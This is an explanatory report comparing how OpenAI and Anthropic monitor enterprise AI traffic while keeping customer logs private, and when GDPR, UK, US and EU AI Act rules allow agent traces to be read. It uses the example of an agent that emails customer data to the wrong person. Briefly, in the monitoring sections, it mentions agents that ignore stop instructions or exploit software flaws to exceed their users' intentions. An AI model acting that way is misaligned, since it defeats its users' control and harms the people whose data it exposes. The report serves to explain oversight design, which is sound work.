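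Five days later, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR, and previewed Private Safety Processing, its version of customer-held monitoring. The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and on September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Competition may have affected the timing, but work on the design had begun earlier. Eight members of a security group for large financial institutions had spent months on it with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

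Anthropic then let eligible customers use the Fable models under ZDR until EFS was ready. As of November 24, 2026, this permission covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for a customer's own internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it. These customers have had only the checks on each request, without 30-day storage or monitoring across requests. Anthropic evidently accepted that risk for selected businesses, so it cannot have considered storage essential for every customer. EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24 in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

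### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's terms of November 23, 2026 include a version of Private Safety Processing for customers with ZDR, who must set up storage that they control. According to OpenAI's August preview, it works as follows:

1. The customer's program sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check it on its own.
2. OpenAI answers. The prompt and the response remain in the customer's storage.
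3. OpenAI's automated systems read related requests together and look for patterns.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and appeal, and may share content with OpenAI to support its case.

If these systems flagged Pell's errand, OpenAI's staff might learn only that someone at Aldgate had triggered a high-severity alert for data theft. Aldgate would have to find the two Marshes in the trace. If OpenAI restricted the account, Aldgate could explain the mistake, but its best evidence would be the trace. Sharing it unedited would show OpenAI's staff the service notes that the systems had kept from them.

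OpenAI also wants to detect agents that misbehave on their own, such as an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. A classifier can recognize this only if its input includes both the instruction and the later actions. This is easy within one run but harder if the agent has handed the work to a helper.

### When OpenAI stores the content itself

Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, runs the same kind of automated checks on encrypted logs that OpenAI stores itself, again without routine human review. For the interfaces this option covers, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, so the logs may not contain a complete record of an agent's run.

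OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer, after written notice, and to retain that customer's content under this arrangement instead. The terms do not require OpenAI to tie this change to severe risk activity, as they do for Safety Retention. The customer can stop using the model before the change takes effect.

In this version, OpenAI could decrypt the logs without the customer's help unless the customer controls the encryption keys. In August OpenAI described an option in which it would store the content and the customer would control the keys, so OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. The November terms describe the logs as encrypted and refer readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. A customer moved to Private Retention should confirm that it controls the keys.

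### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, prompts and responses go to the customer's cloud account, in what Anthropic's documentation of December 4, 2026 calls Sealed Safety Data. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. In the beta, customers use Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on where they buy the model. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. The customer sets the access policies, keeps the audit log and encrypts the data with its own keys. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and for each read and write.

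Automated systems then analyze a rolling window of this traffic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that customers would have to keep the data for 30 days, as under the June rule. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. They may also detect an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment.

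When the software detects a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API and load it into the system that collects its other security alerts. The customer then decides what to do. Anthropic's September announcement says these alerts go directly to the customer and mentions no separate signal to Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, learns the category and severity and can act on them. EFS as announced therefore relies more on the customer to investigate and stop possible threats.

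The announcement also describes customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a company that wants all three has to check that it has turned each one on.

Flagged content may be an exception. Anthropic's documentation applies its two-year rule for flagged sessions to ZDR in general and does not distinguish Legacy ZDR from EFS. Yet according to Pogorelec, Anthropic's personnel cannot review conversation content under EFS. Both statements could be true if Anthropic kept flagged text without letting anyone read it, or if the two-year rule applied only to checks on single requests. A bank that chose EFS to prevent Anthropic from keeping flagged text would want the contract to specify whether Anthropic may do so.

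### Agent features that do not work with these systems

EFS restricts agents more than chat applications. As of December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Managed Agents service does not run sessions for customers under EFS, and Anthropic's batch service does not accept new batches from them. Hosting Managed Agents on the customer's own machines does not help, because Anthropic covers that setup only under Legacy ZDR, which normally excludes covered models. Unless Anthropic makes an exception, a company can therefore have only two of Managed Agents, a covered model and zero retention by Anthropic.

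Code execution, uploaded files and the connector to external tool servers still work, but neither EFS nor Legacy ZDR covers them. A developer could therefore set up EFS correctly and still leave tool outputs with Anthropic by adding one of these features to the agent.

Customers who use their own encryption key also lose structured outputs on covered models. This feature forces a model's answers or tool calls into a fixed format. An agent that relies on it to produce valid database queries would need another way to catch malformed ones.

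To use Fable 5.2 under EFS for Pell's errand, Aldgate would have to run the agent's loop on its own server, where Anthropic's shell, text editor and memory tools would still work. OpenAI's arrangements have a similar gap, since its hosted agents and saved conversations are ineligible for both ZDR and Private Retention.

The table compares the four arrangements. It leaves out legal duties to keep or report content, including OpenAI's rule on images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

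| Arrangement | Where content is stored | Whose software reads it | Who receives alerts | When provider staff can read content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | The provider's | The provider | Through a controlled path, for example after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Anthropic's, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | The customer | Never, according to Pogorelec; the two-year rule leaves some doubt |
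| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | OpenAI's | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | In OpenAI's encrypted logs | OpenAI's | As in the row above, according to the August preview | If the customer shares it |

Neither company offers customer-held monitoring on personal subscriptions. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models.

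### What the provider's software can still see

Both companies promise to keep content from their employees, but wherever the data is stored, their own software must decrypt it before scanning it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this its main criticism. A customer's encryption key protects the trace from someone who steals a disk and from an administrator who has no access to the key, but not from a program that the customer has authorized to use the key.

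The program's permitted output then determines what the provider can learn. If a safety signal consists of one of 20 categories and one of four severity levels, there are only 80 possible signals, so each carries about 6 bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. Such a signal cannot quote a customer's service note, but it can still be revealing. For example, a series of biology alerts might suggest what a drug company is working on.

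This limit holds only if the program sends nothing else. The provider writes the program, chooses the categories and can change both. As of early September, neither company had published the specific criteria its software would use to flag something as unsafe, or an independent audit of the software's design. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata, telemetry and the safety signals themselves.

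The people whose data appear in a trace have different interests from the customer. For the woman who had a stroke, EFS is better than Anthropic's 30-day rule because her service note stays with a company that already has it. But EFS may be worse for her than Legacy ZDR, under which Anthropic discards the note after each answer and Aldgate may never have logged it. EFS puts a new copy in Aldgate's cloud account, where the company's security staff may read it when they investigate an alert. In Anthropic's table of eligible features, "not stored" under EFS means only that Anthropic doesn't store the data.

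### False alarms and unfamiliar failures

In the 40-request example, a 27% probability of misuse means that about 73% of users with such a record are honest, so someone has to tell the two groups apart. Anthropic agrees that human review of flags adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and EFS gives this job to the customer.

The customer may well be better at reviewing a single case. If the monitor wrongly flagged Pell's email as data theft, Aldgate could ask her and would soon learn of the dispute with Rennick. A reviewer at Anthropic would see a list of 212 customers going to a stranger and might reasonably suspect theft.

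But the provider is less able to learn from a false alarm. No Anthropic employee can open the trace to find out why the software raised it, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the content to train its classifiers. OpenAI can count its alerts by category and see how many customers appeal, which might show that one category is unreliable. To find out why, it would need customers to share examples, and a customer with a confidential trace and no penalty to contest has little reason to share it.

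Unfamiliar failures are harder still, because the software can report only what its designers built it to detect. Mistaking Paula Marsh for Paul Marsh is not a cyberattack or a biological threat, so unless the email happened to resemble data theft, the software would raise no alert and the provider would not know that its model confuses people with similar names. The June rule would not have helped much here, since human review under that rule also normally follows a flag. By moving from the June rule to customer-held monitoring, the provider mainly loses the chance to read flagged traces and notice problems that the classifier was not designed to detect.

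Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests how useful such reading can be. It describes operations that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. The team used what it learned to strengthen Anthropic's safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It probably could not have written these case studies from categories and severity levels alone.

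The same cases offer little support for applying stricter monitoring only to covered models. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission), involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This does not show that covered models are safe, because Anthropic designated the first covered model only in June and chose the cases because they were notable, not as a representative sample. Still, a business with Legacy ZDR can use the kinds of model involved in nearly all these cases, leaving no stored record for monitoring across requests.

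### Verifying the promises with confidential computing

A customer that cannot inspect the provider's software has to trust the provider's description of it. Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt text to classify it. While the program runs, the decrypted text is in the computer's memory, where someone with enough control over the machine could copy it.

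Confidential computing closes off much of that access. The processor runs the program in an isolated area whose memory other software on the machine cannot read, even if an administrator controls that software. A second technique, remote attestation, lets an outsider check which program is running there:

1. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the program it has loaded. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
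2. It signs the hash with a key that is anchored in the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.
4. If they match, the customer's key service releases the decryption key to that program and to no other.

In safety monitoring, this would let Aldgate confirm that only the approved program could decrypt Pell's trace. If an auditor had established that the program could send out only a category and a severity, Aldgate would no longer have to rely on the provider's word for that limit.

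Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. Somebody still has to examine the code and the classifier, and a provider may be unwilling to show either to every customer. Each update also changes the hash. Customers can approve every update themselves, which delays protection against new kinds of attack, or accept updates automatically, which means trusting the provider again not to add a new output.

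In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that these techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The remaining challenges Tetali lists include software updates, trust boundaries, appeals and incidents. Appeals and incidents, like false alarms, are difficult because someone has to establish what happened in a system designed to keep people out.

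Google and Meta have described confidential systems for running AI models. Google says its Private AI Compute runs models on its own AI chips. Only attested programs can run on the system's trusted machines, administrators cannot access those machines, and the machines verify one another before exchanging data. Meta says it built Private Processing for WhatsApp so that messages sent for AI processing do not become available to Meta or WhatsApp. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and both systems answer users' requests privately, which is a different task from searching weeks of a company's traces for misuse.

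There is less public evidence about customer-held monitoring. OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement describe storage, keys and access rules but do not mention confidential computing or attestation. Under EFS, a customer can check part of the arrangement with ordinary tools. Aldgate controls the storage and the audit log, so it could see when the monitoring software read Pell's trace, but the log would not show what the software did with the text afterward.

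## When data protection law allows a trace to be read

Suppose Aldgate learns that its offer went to Paula Marsh, and someone wants to read Pell's trace to find out why. Whether the law allows this depends on who the reader is and what they hope to learn. Assume Aldgate is British and also sells to customers in Ireland, so it has to follow both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version. The two are nearly identical on most of the points below.

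Aldgate's engineer may read the parts of the trace that explain the mistake, and may even be required to do so. The model provider's staff need a separate justification for using the trace to improve their model. An outside researcher will usually need a version without the customers' details.

### Whether the trace is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of Pell's trace is personal data, including the customer table, both Marshes' addresses and Pell's own instruction, which shows what she did at work. Rennick's prices and the mail password are not, although contracts and trade-secret law may protect the prices. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes consulting it as well as storing it, so an engineer needs a legal basis to open the trace even if they copy nothing.

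The most detailed regulatory guidance on agents comes from the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, described the AEPD as the first authority in Europe to publish such elaborate guidance on them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) warns that an agent's logs may include people whose data the task should never have involved. Pell's colleague is one example, because settling a dispute over motors did not require knowing about his surgery.

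### Who is controller and who is processor

The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Aldgate chose to use an agent to settle its dispute, so it is the controller for Pell's errand. The AEPD treats an outside service as a processor if the service receives personal data as part of the task or supplies the whole agent.

The provider's role can change with its purpose, even for the same trace. If Aldgate asks Anthropic to find out why the email was misdirected, Anthropic reads the trace as Aldgate's processor. If Anthropic then uses the trace to study how its models confuse similar names, it is pursuing its own purpose, and the GDPR makes it the controller for that use. Anthropic would need its own legal basis, and Aldgate would need one for letting Anthropic use the data this way.

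If Aldgate and a university designed a study together, they would probably be joint controllers. Joint controllers need not carry equal responsibility but must set out who is responsible for what, according to the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

The roles of controller and processor are harder to assign when several companies' software contributes to one run. The ICO listed this among the new risks in a January 2026 report on agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that in October the ICO asked what developers should tell the businesses that deploy their agents so that those businesses can work out who holds each role.

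### When Aldgate has to investigate

Aldgate's agent emailed 212 customers' details to a stranger, which the GDPR calls a personal data breach. Aldgate must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, Aldgate must also tell the customers. In every case, it must record what happened, the effects and its response.

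Aldgate can hardly do this without reading steps 4, 6 and 7, so "legal obligation," one of the GDPR's six legal bases, covers the investigation. The provider, as processor, must help. But legal obligation covers only what Aldgate needs to handle the breach, so it would not let Aldgate collect a thousand other runs to see how often its agents confuse people with similar names.

### The legitimate-interests test

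Most of the other legal bases fit that wider research badly. Consent would have to come from everyone in the traces. Performance of a contract doesn't work either, because Aldgate can supply a stairlift without studying its agent. Private organizations are therefore likely to rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to pass a three-step test:

1. **Purpose.** The organization identifies a specific and lawful interest.
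2. **Necessity.** It shows that it needs the data for that purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. **Balancing.** It checks that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own. Their reasonable expectations matter here, as do the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards.

The table applies the test to three possible readers, leaving aside the health data, which have stricter rules.

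| Step | Aldgate, studying its own agent | The provider, improving its model | An outside lab, studying agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stopping misdirected emails is a clear interest | "Reducing confusion between similar names" is specific; "improving our services" is vague | Sound if the lab has a defined question |
| Necessity | It needs both address-book entries, but not the service notes | Invented names might reproduce the mistake | It will rarely need real names |
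| Balancing | Customers would expect Aldgate to fix the fault | Many customers don't know that the provider is involved | Customers have no relationship with the lab |
| Likely result | Passes for the relevant steps | Depends on the safeguards | Fails for the full trace, may pass for an edited one |

Necessity is probably the hardest step to judge. A provider that already knows its model confuses the two Marshes can test it with invented address books and does not need Pell's. But a provider looking for failures it has not thought of can't design tests for them, so it has a stronger case for reading real traces. It would still have to explain why it needs whole traces and how many it needs.

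Monitoring for attacks is easier to justify. AEPD accepts legitimate interests as the basis for the cybersecurity processing that agents require, if it is necessary and proportionate. The UK has gone further by listing a few "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime, for which organizations can skip the balancing step. A provider could perhaps use this to look for fraud in traces from the UK, but the list does not include research into an agent's ordinary mistakes.

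### Why Pell's agreement does not cover everyone else

If the agent asked Pell whether the provider could use her session for research and she clicked "yes," she could agree at most for herself. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person whose data an organization wants to use. A well-designed opt-in can make her choice clearer, but it can't extend her consent to other people's data. Even her own consent would be doubtful if her employer asked for it, because regulators question whether employees feel free to refuse.

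The provider would therefore need another legal basis for the customers, the colleague and the two Marshes, most likely legitimate interests. It would also normally have to tell them within a month that it has their data. Under the GDPR, the provider is exempt if telling them would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but it must then protect them in other ways, for example by publishing a notice. Aldgate has its own duty to inform them. AEPD says that if an agent sends personal data to another company's AI service, the controller must inform both the users and the other people concerned.

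Those people can also object to processing that relies on legitimate interests and ask for a copy of their data. According to the AEPD, an agent and its memory must be configured so that such requests can be handled, and a duly justified request might extend to the prompts that employees typed. A customer's name could appear in hundreds of traces, and Aldgate would have to search all of them to answer her request.

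### Compatibility with the original purpose

Aldgate collected its customers' addresses and service notes to install and repair stairlifts. Under the GDPR, it may use them for another purpose if that purpose is compatible with the first. To judge compatibility, a controller must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards.

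Studying the agent that handles Aldgate's customer business is fairly close to the original purpose. Improving a general-purpose model for the provider's other customers is much further from it, and the service notes count against that use. Aldgate cannot avoid the question by defining its purpose as "running AI agents," since the ICO lists overly broad purposes among the risks of agentic AI. If Aldgate adopts a new purpose, AEPD says the company must tell people before it starts.

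Regulators have published few worked examples. The ICO's October call for evidence asked organizations for real compatibility assessments, according to Rijo.

### What counts as research

The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if the researchers adopt the safeguards in Article 89. They must limit the data to what the study needs and pseudonymize it where they can, by replacing names and other direct identifiers. They must use data that no longer identifies anyone if it would serve just as well. Researchers who meet these conditions may keep personal data longer than other controllers, and can refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the research.

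Article 89 does not supply a legal basis, so a researcher still needs one of the six legal bases. The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and UK law expressly allows research to be commercial. But Article 89 does not cover everything that a company calls research. A published study of how agents fail, with a stated method, has a good case for being counted as research, while an engineer's work to fix one product probably does not, even if both involve reading the same traces.

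### Minimization and storage limits

Anyone who may read a trace must still use no more personal data than the task requires. AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the whole list, but it would use less data by asking the organizer about that one person. Under the same approach, Aldgate's engineer would see the two address-book entries, the agent's reasoning about them and the header of the email, with the 212 rows removed. Software can do some of this redaction automatically.

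Storage limits are harder to reconcile with analysis, because an engineer can't know in advance which trace will matter. AEPD recommends both strict deletion dates and records of what information the agent processed, which sources it consulted, and what its services received and returned. It avoids a contradiction by keeping these records in separate places. Components that many tasks share, such as a language model, should log only where a request came from and what type it was. The controller then keeps the content in a separate log for each kind of task.

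For Aldgate, this would mean zero data retention at the provider and storing the trace on its own server until a set deletion date. Other laws require some organizations to keep logs for longer.

### Health and other special-category data

The GDPR prohibits using health data and several other sensitive types, such as data about religion or sexual orientation, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. A provider needs an exception as well as a legal basis, so passing the legitimate-interests test alone would not let it study the service note about the stroke. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, and research that a specific law permits, but none covers ordinary product improvement.

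Pell's trace may contain more health data than the two obvious notes. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicine reveals health information, even if the medicine may be for someone else. By similar reasoning, every entry in a list of stairlift owners might be health data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set.

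This is a problem for the breach investigation, because the GDPR has no general exception for such investigations. Aldgate could rely on the exception for legal claims if it expects customers to sue. Hiding the text of the notes from the engineer would be safer, since the engineer only needs to know that the agent attached them.

Europrivacy reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, opened a consultation, running until October 30, 2026, on draft guidelines that address this prohibition. The EDPB accepts that the court's reasoning may help some controllers that take measures to keep sensitive data out, but only case by case, and emphasizes that there is no general exemption. A company that stores every tool output without filtering out sensitive data, such as mentions of an illness, could hardly claim to have taken such measures.

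### When a pseudonymized trace is still personal data

If Aldgate replaced every name in the trace with a code and kept the key, the trace would still be personal data in Aldgate's hands. The answer is less obvious for a lab that received only the coded version. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on September 4, 2025.

The case arose from the rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several people complained that they had not been told that comments would be shared with Deloitte.

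The EU Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymized data is personal data depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The same file can therefore be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. The court also held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). It assessed the duty to inform people from the controller's position when the data was collected, so the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

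A lab with only the coded version might therefore fall outside the GDPR, but Aldgate would still have to tell its customers about the lab. Traces are harder to disguise than short comments. If the coded version still mentions Rennick, a job title and the date of the dispute, the lab could probably find Paul Marsh online. The provider could identify him even more easily if it still held the original trace, since it could match the two versions line by line. A contract that forbids identification helps Aldgate's case but does not make identification harder.

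The judgment does not bind UK courts, although the ICO also accepts that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under one amendment, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, information would not necessarily count as personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person. This could have made it easier to share pseudonymized traces. The EDPB objected, as did Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

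The member states sided with the regulators in their common position, announced on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that it keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization. It would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that the Council's position makes data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of privacy. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, has criticized the Commission's original training proposals for creating more problems than they solve.

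None of these GDPR changes was law as of late October 2026. According to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and final negotiations with the Council could not begin until Parliament agreed its position. Parliament's June vote on simplifying the AI Act concerned a separate law. Even if the training provisions pass, a company relying on them would have to show that having an engineer read a trace to diagnose a fault is part of training a model.

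### Impact assessments and access from abroad

Before starting work that is likely to put people at high risk, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. AEPD says that using an agent does not always require one, but that a controller should review any assessment it has already made for the same task. Reading a single trace after a breach would rarely require an assessment, but a permanent program in which engineers read thousands of traces containing health data almost certainly would.

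The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and the EDPB counts remote access as a transfer. If Aldgate stores its traces in Dublin and a US contractor opens them from Denver, Aldgate has transferred whatever personal data the contractor can see. Aldgate then needs a recognized safeguard, such as a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses approved for the purpose.

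*EDPS v SRB* makes the position less clear if the contractor sees only coded traces, because the data may then not be personal for the contractor, though they are still personal for Aldgate. The judgment concerned the duty to inform people and did not settle how the transfer rules apply, so a cautious exporter would keep the safeguard in place.

### The state of UK guidance on agents

As of November 2026, the ICO has published several documents on agents but no finished guidance. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's January report was expressly not guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27.

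The ICO's call for evidence ran from October 8 to November 20. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the call is not binding, but sets out how the ICO reads existing law and will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In it, the ICO asks about logs that record each agent's identity and actions and reveal any tampering. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its AI guidance as forthcoming.

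Organizations can't use this delay as a defense, since the GDPR already applies to agents. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

### US laws on interception and stored messages

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting communications in transit, but allows it if one party consents. A model provider is usually the intended recipient of an agent's requests, so reading them is not interception. The emails in Pell's inbox had already arrived when the agent opened them, so the Stored Communications Act applies instead. That law punishes unauthorized access, but a company may authorize access to a mail system it runs.

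The Stored Communications Act also bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents unless an exception applies, such as the consent of the sender or a recipient. It is unsettled how far the Act applies to AI providers. If it does apply, a provider's own engineers could read stored traces more easily than the provider could share them with an outside safety lab. The provider could still give the lab metadata, since the Act mainly restricts disclosing metadata to the government.

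Some states are stricter. California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, which matters for agents that handle live calls or chats. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called Verizon and other companies sued over Google's AI software for call centers. A federal judge let the case proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, such as training models, whether or not it did so. Other judges have treated a vendor as an extension of its client unless the vendor actually uses the data for itself. Under the *Ambriz* approach, a contract that merely permits a provider to study traces could expose the provider to a lawsuit.

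### Health privacy in the United States

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most clinics and the companies that handle data for them, but not to most other businesses. If Aldgate were an American company selling stairlifts directly to the public, HIPAA probably wouldn't cover it, so the law wouldn't protect the service note about the stroke. Some states fill part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires ordinary businesses to get consent for many uses of health data.

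If a clinic ran the agent, its staff could review traces to assess the quality of care, using no more information than necessary. The conditions are stricter for research aimed at general knowledge, which normally requires the patients' written authorization, a waiver from a review board, or data with the identifying details removed. The model provider can use the traces only as its agreement with the clinic allows, and that agreement might not cover studying its own model.

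### Legal privilege

When the agent searched Pell's inbox for "Rennick," it could have found a message in which Aldgate's lawyer said the company's case was weak. Legal privilege normally lets Aldgate withhold such a message from Rennick in a lawsuit. But privilege depends on confidentiality, so Aldgate could lose the privilege by letting an outsider read the message.

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used a consumer account without his lawyers' direction, and Anthropic's terms allowed the company to disclose the data. Privilege would be easier to defend for a business account with strict confidentiality terms, particularly if a lawyer had directed the work. Sending the same trace to a research lab would add a reader who has no part in the legal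 advice. Aldgate can avoid a dispute over privilege by keeping its lawyers' messages out of the agent's reach, or by removing them before anyone outside the company sees the trace.

### Employees whose sessions are logged

A trace also shows how Pell works, including when she started, what she asked for and whether she noticed the mistake. An employer that collects traces to study its agent can easily end up monitoring its staff. AEPD lists the profiling of users as a threat, but also says that records can help an employer prevent employees from misusing an agent.

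European law limits how employers can monitor employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account. The court considered whether the employer had warned him in advance, how intrusive the monitoring was and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, if employees have elected a works council, the company needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor their behavior or performance. This could well include software that records agent sessions.

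American employers have more freedom, although New York requires private employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it. Where no such rule applies, contracts and company policies largely determine whether a manager may read an employee's sessions.

Employees can use the same records to defend themselves. If Aldgate blamed Pell for the email, she could ask for her personal data in the trace, which would show that she never chose Paula Marsh. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki also reports, the Commission's Omnibus proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

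## Laws and court orders that require logs to be kept or disclosed

Data protection law mostly pushes organizations to keep fewer traces and delete them sooner, but other laws require some organizations to keep logs, report incidents or hand records to an opponent in court. Some of these duties cover more content than others. A company can often comply with the EU's AI Act by keeping a log of events, but a court can order it to hand over whole conversations.

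### Which agents the AI Act's logging rules cover

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, so the same agent can be high-risk in one job and not in another. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, grading students and examining asylum claims. An agent that performs only a narrow procedural task in one of these areas may be exempt, but not if it profiles people.

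Settling a dispute over motors is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these rules don't cover Pell's task. They would cover Aldgate if it used the same agent to rank applicants for sales jobs in Ireland. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If Aldgate used a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, it could become the provider of that system and take on a provider's heavier duties.

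### What an event log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act does not define an event or require a full transcript.

The EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Legislators required input data only for these systems, so others can probably comply by logging less.

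For an agent that ranks job applicants, the log might record the model version, each tool call, each applicant's number and score, and whether a recruiter overruled the agent. It would not need to copy the applications. But if the agent marked people down for career gaps, the log would show their low scores without the reason. A company that logs only metadata may miss the kind of risk Article 12 is meant to reveal.

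Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Each company only has to keep the logs under its control, so the Act does not rule out zero data retention (ZDR) at the model provider.

### Monitoring, incident reports and the new dates

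Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyze data on how the system performs after sale. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but the Act does not entitle the provider to read every trace. A provider that stores no traces would have to arrange for deployers to send error reports, statistics or selected examples.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the applicant-ranking agent emailed 212 applications to a stranger,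 Aldgate might have to report the leak under Article 73 as well as the GDPR, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This law is separate from the proposed GDPR changes and was in force by July 29, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems classed as high-risk by purpose, such as those used in recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that the EU already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

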